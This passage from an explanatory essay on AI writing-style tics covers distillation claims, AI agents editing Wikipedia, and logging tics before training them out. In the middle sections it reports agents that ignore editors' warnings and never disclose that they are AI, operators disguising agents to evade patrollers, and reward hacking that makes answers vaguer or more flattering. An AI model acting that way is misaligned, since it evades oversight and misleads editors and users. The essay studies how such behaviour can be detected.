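If only 5% of models that didn't copy would resemble ChatGPT, the probability of copying would rise to about 95%. Nobody has measured how often models that didn't copy resemble ChatGPT, and the rate probably increases as more machine text reaches the web. Copyleaks' 74.2% is the share of texts that matched, not the probability that DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

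People now make similar claims with less evidence. *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026), a blog post, attributes the Claude-like voice of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to distillation without measuring the resemblance. The post also suggests that people who read a lot of Claude's output may be picking up its style. If so, a new model could also learn some of that style from human writing.

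Style is therefore a reason to ask a company about its training data, but to establish copying, an investigator would need records of that data or of large numbers of requests to the other company's model.

### Origin and conduct

None of these methods tests whether an AI system is honest or safe. According to TomWikiAssist's blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent's edits cited verifiable sources. Patrollers who recognized its prose still had to open the sources to find out whether that was true. Errors can also appear without a familiar tic, as when the chatbot reversed a student's reasoning while correcting the grammar.

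The documented cases can also make style seem more useful than it is, because people hear only about the agents that get caught. On 19 March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. According to The Wikipedian, neither account was hard to catch, and the greater concern is agents that show none of the known signs and never disclose that they are AI.

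Suppose 100 agents are editing a website. Half write in a chatbot's default style, and the operators of the other half have disguised it. If editors catch 80% of the agents with the default style and 10% of the disguised ones, they will know of 45 agents, only 5 of them disguised. Disguise will look rare to them, although 45 disguised agents are still editing. Removing a lot of careless machine text is worthwhile, but the editors can learn little about the agents they missed from the ones they caught.

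For institutions that can test for it, a watermark could partly replace stylistic tics as a way to tell where a text came from. It could not replace the goblins as a symptom of a reward distorting the model's answers, because developers choose a watermark deliberately and it would look the same with or without the distortion.

### Recording a tic before removing it

A developer could try to keep a tic's diagnostic value by recording the tic before training it out. The goblin investigation suggests that this record should include samples of the model's text, or at least counts of every word, because a list of known tics would omit those nobody had noticed yet. OpenAI added "goblin" to its check only after a safety researcher asked, but it could still compare the word's use before and after a release because it had data from before anyone took an interest in the word.

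The samples also need to be large. Suppose a word appears in one answer out of 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did. In 2,000 answers from each version, the expected number of uses would rise from 0.2 to 0.55, and there would be a 47% chance that neither sample contained the word. In a million answers from each, the expected number would rise from 100 to 275, and the random variation in the first figure would typically be only about 10.

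Outside records are useful but can miss this kind of fault. Druck gave every model the same standard prompt, but the goblin references were concentrated in one little-used personality, so a similar collection of articles might have contained hardly any. A developer's log should therefore keep each personality and product separate. It should also include answers written without any instruction that bans particular words, because such a ban would hide the habit.

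The log can preserve evidence of an old fault, but a retrained model may not show a new fault in the same way. If training has taught a model never to mention goblins, a later reward for whimsical metaphors might make it mention otters instead, which counts of every word could reveal. But the reward might also make its answers vaguer or more flattering, and there might be no single word whose count would reveal that change.

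Developers can reduce this loss by removing tics late in training and keeping the version from just before that step. They could then test both versions and still trace a strange habit in the earlier one to its cause. Boggia's adapter, the small set of extra weights that reduced the stock contrast, would make this particularly easy because a developer can switch it off. Developers can therefore diagnose problems without making users put up with the tics, provided they look for a tic's cause before removing it.

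Logs and earlier versions would help people outside the company less. If developers published samples from each release, researchers could still train classifiers to recognize models that are no longer available. But a Wikipedia patroller reviewing a new article would have only the released model's prose as evidence.
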